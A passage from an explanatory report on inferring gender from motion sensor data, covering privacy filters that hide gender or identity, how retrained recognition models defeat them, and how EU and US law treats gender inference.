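If the second network mislabels 10% of women and 30% of men, E_gender is 0.2 and the first term is 0.3α. If the network can only guess, E_gender is ½ and the term is zero. After each change to the filter, the other two networks retrain on its new output, so the filter has to remove both the clues the old classifier used and those a new one could find.

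Boutet and colleagues trained the filter on recordings of 24 people and also tested it on a second dataset of 58 people. They report that it cut the accuracy of gender inference from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%, and that of activity recognition only from 95% to 92%. The version for everyday use, which has to work out what the user is doing, did less well, with activity recognition falling to 75% on the first dataset.

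The 57% appears to be for single 2.5-second stretches, and an app would receive thousands of them. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 stretches, or about four minutes of walking, would be right about 92% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because errors that come from a person's build tend to recur. Still, a filter that nearly hides gender in one stretch may not hide it over a whole day.

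A filter like this protects against exposure better than against misgendering. The hypothetical app compares declared gender with inferred sex for 10,000 users, 100 of them transgender. If filtered data reduced its accuracy on recorded sex to 57%, it would flag 57 transgender users and 4,257 cisgender ones, so a flag would reveal almost nothing about whether a user is transgender. But if the company kept using the inferred labels to address people, it would misgender 43% of its cisgender users.

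The phone also needs the user's gender, coded as one of two values, to compare the filter's 36 versions and choose between them during the day. A non-binary user would have no accurate value to enter.

### Filters that hide identity

Most research on filters for headset motion aims to hide who someone is. Of the 50 papers on defences that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 42 deal with recognising individuals and only six with demographic traits such as gender or age.

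Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, developed one such filter for players of Beat Saber. They first trained one network to judge whether two recordings show the same actions and another to judge whether they show the same player. The filter then takes 30 seconds of movement and 32 random numbers, and returns altered movement. Its training objective has four parts:

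1. The actions in a first recording should stay the same after filtering.
2. The actions in a second recording by the same player should stay the same too.
3. If both recordings use the same random numbers, they should seem to come from one player.
4. If they use different random numbers, they should seem to come from two different players.

The filter uses new random numbers for each session, so a player looks like one stranger throughout a session and a different one in the next. In a simulation, it changed players' scores by only 0.7% on average.

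The table compares it with an earlier filter, MetaGuard, and with MIRAGE, a filter for whole-body skeletons that Carr and colleagues published in November 2026. The figures show how often a strong recognition model identified the right person. For the last column, the model was trained on filtered recordings.

| Filter | People to choose from | No filter | Filter, model not retrained | Filter, model retrained |
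|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGuard | 1,000 | 96.5% | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| Deep motion masking | 1,000 | 96.5% | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| MIRAGE | 40 | 75.4% | 10.4% | 43.4% |

Retraining made MetaGuard almost useless and recovered much of what MIRAGE had hidden. Another retrained model identified people 49.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing. Carr and colleagues state that MIRAGE reduces identification but does not make anyone anonymous.

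Deep motion masking did far better, but its test was easier. The 0.1% comes from a model with the same design as the one that guided the filter's training, so the filter was especially effective against it. A different retrained model reached only 3.5%, but none of the attacking models trained on more than one filtered session per person. MIRAGE uses no randomness, so it always alters the same movement in the same way, which makes it easier for an attacker to prepare matching examples.

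A filter that hides identity does not necessarily hide sex, although Nair, Guo and colleagues argue that in practice it must also hide the traits that go with identity. Suppose a filter made each of 500 women look like another woman in the group, chosen at random, and did the same for 500 men. An attacker would identify the right person about once in 500 tries but could still infer everyone's sex perfectly. Ibragimov and colleagues also warn that protection against recognition may leave demographic traits exposed. Carr and colleagues state that their tests do not cover the inference of sex.

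### Whether filters would withstand the newest models

Boutet's filter and deep motion masking both predate Sensori and Apple's accelerometer model, so their published tests do not show whether they could hide sex from either. Two findings give reason to doubt that they could. Apple's model inferred sex from tiny vibrations even after the researchers had rescaled every recording, so the information survives some simple changes to the signal. In *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification*, Nair, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that identification remained nearly perfect after each type of degradation they applied to headset data.

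Retraining a model to infer sex is also easier than retraining one to identify someone. An attacker needs examples of a particular player's movement to identify that player, but can train a sex classifier on public recordings of other people after running them through the filter. *CLOAK* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2025) presents a newer filter that lets users change which traits it hides with little retraining, but its threat model assumes that the company receiving the data does not know about the filter. Only five of the defence papers in Ibragimov's review report results for both attackers who know about the filter and attackers who do not.

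A convincing test would retrain a model of Sensori's size on a large set of filtered recordings, and then measure how well it inferred sex from a full day or week of data from people who were not in that set.

Even a perfect filter on a phone or headset would help only if the device's owner could trust the manufacturer, because the manufacturer can read the sensors before the filter acts. Ibragimov and colleagues found only three papers on defences that act earlier, by changing the movement itself or interfering with the sensor. Pedestrians recorded by someone else's camera cannot install a filter on it.

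### Asking, or not inferring at all

Asking people their gender, and letting them decline to answer, deals with the errors that the other remedies leave. An agender person can say so in a free-text field, and someone who rejects labels can leave it blank. The stored answer can still leak, so a company that has no use for it should not ask. For example, a phone can greet its owner by name without any record of their gender.

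Choosing not to infer gender leaves the information in the data. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that a model trained to recognise individuals can often be retrained to predict gender just by swapping the labels. A company that keeps or sells embeddings like Sensori's has therefore not prevented the inference, even if it never infers gender itself. It would need to delete recordings and embeddings it no longer needs, and restrict what recipients may do with them.

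### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not ban gender inference. Article 5 bans software that sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. That would cover software that inferred sexual orientation from a person's walk, as Krohn fears. The list omits sex, gender and gender identity, and this does not look like an oversight, because the Act's introductory notes mention sex as an example of a biometric category and gait as an example of a behavioural feature.

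Gender inference may still count as high-risk, though the Act's wording does not settle the question. The Act classes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes" as high-risk. Sex is a protected attribute in European discrimination law, which supports including gender inference. But an introductory note links the phrase to the sensitive data listed in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and sex is not on that list.

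Developers of high-risk systems will have to use sufficiently representative data, look for bias and make human oversight possible. They will also have to tell customers how accurate the system is, including for particular groups of people where appropriate. That duty could produce the separate figures for transgender people that gait research lacks. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

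A separate duty requires anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system to tell the people exposed to it. The Act's timetable set August 2026 as the start date, and the delay to the high-risk duties does not change it. The duty should cover an advertising screen that guesses the gender of passers-by. Systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime are exempt, which could include some of the police uses Krohn worries about. Telling people about a system makes its use less secret but does not correct a wrong label.

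Data protection law covers some of the remaining harms. According to Ovalle and colleagues, the GDPR's list of sensitive data does not name transgender status, but it covers details such as gender reassignment. An inferred label of "male" or "female" is therefore unlikely to be sensitive data on its own. A list of users whose inferred sex differs from their declared gender is more likely to qualify, because it can reveal who is transgender.

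The GDPR also lets people ask companies to correct or delete their data, which can help someone whose old gender is still on file. Ovalle and colleagues note that this right has exemptions and is slow to enforce when many companies hold copies.

### American law

When Ovalle and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, the United States had no comprehensive federal data protection law and relied on state laws and separate laws for particular kinds of data. They point out that the Texas law on biometric identifiers does not include gait or accelerometer data in its definition. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act also omits gait and lists only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry.

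Under these definitions, scanning faces to label the training data, as in *From Face to Gait*, might require consent in Illinois, while running the finished model on people's gait data would not. California's privacy law covers gait patterns, but only where they contain identifying information. A company could argue that a gender label doesn't identify anyone because half the population shares it.

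Discrimination law applies to what an organisation does with a label. In 2020, the US Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that firing someone for being transgender is unlawful sex discrimination. Ovalle and colleagues add that more than 20 states ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and transgender status in some form, in areas such as housing and credit. But claimants have to prove why the decision went against them, which is hard if they do not know the label exists.
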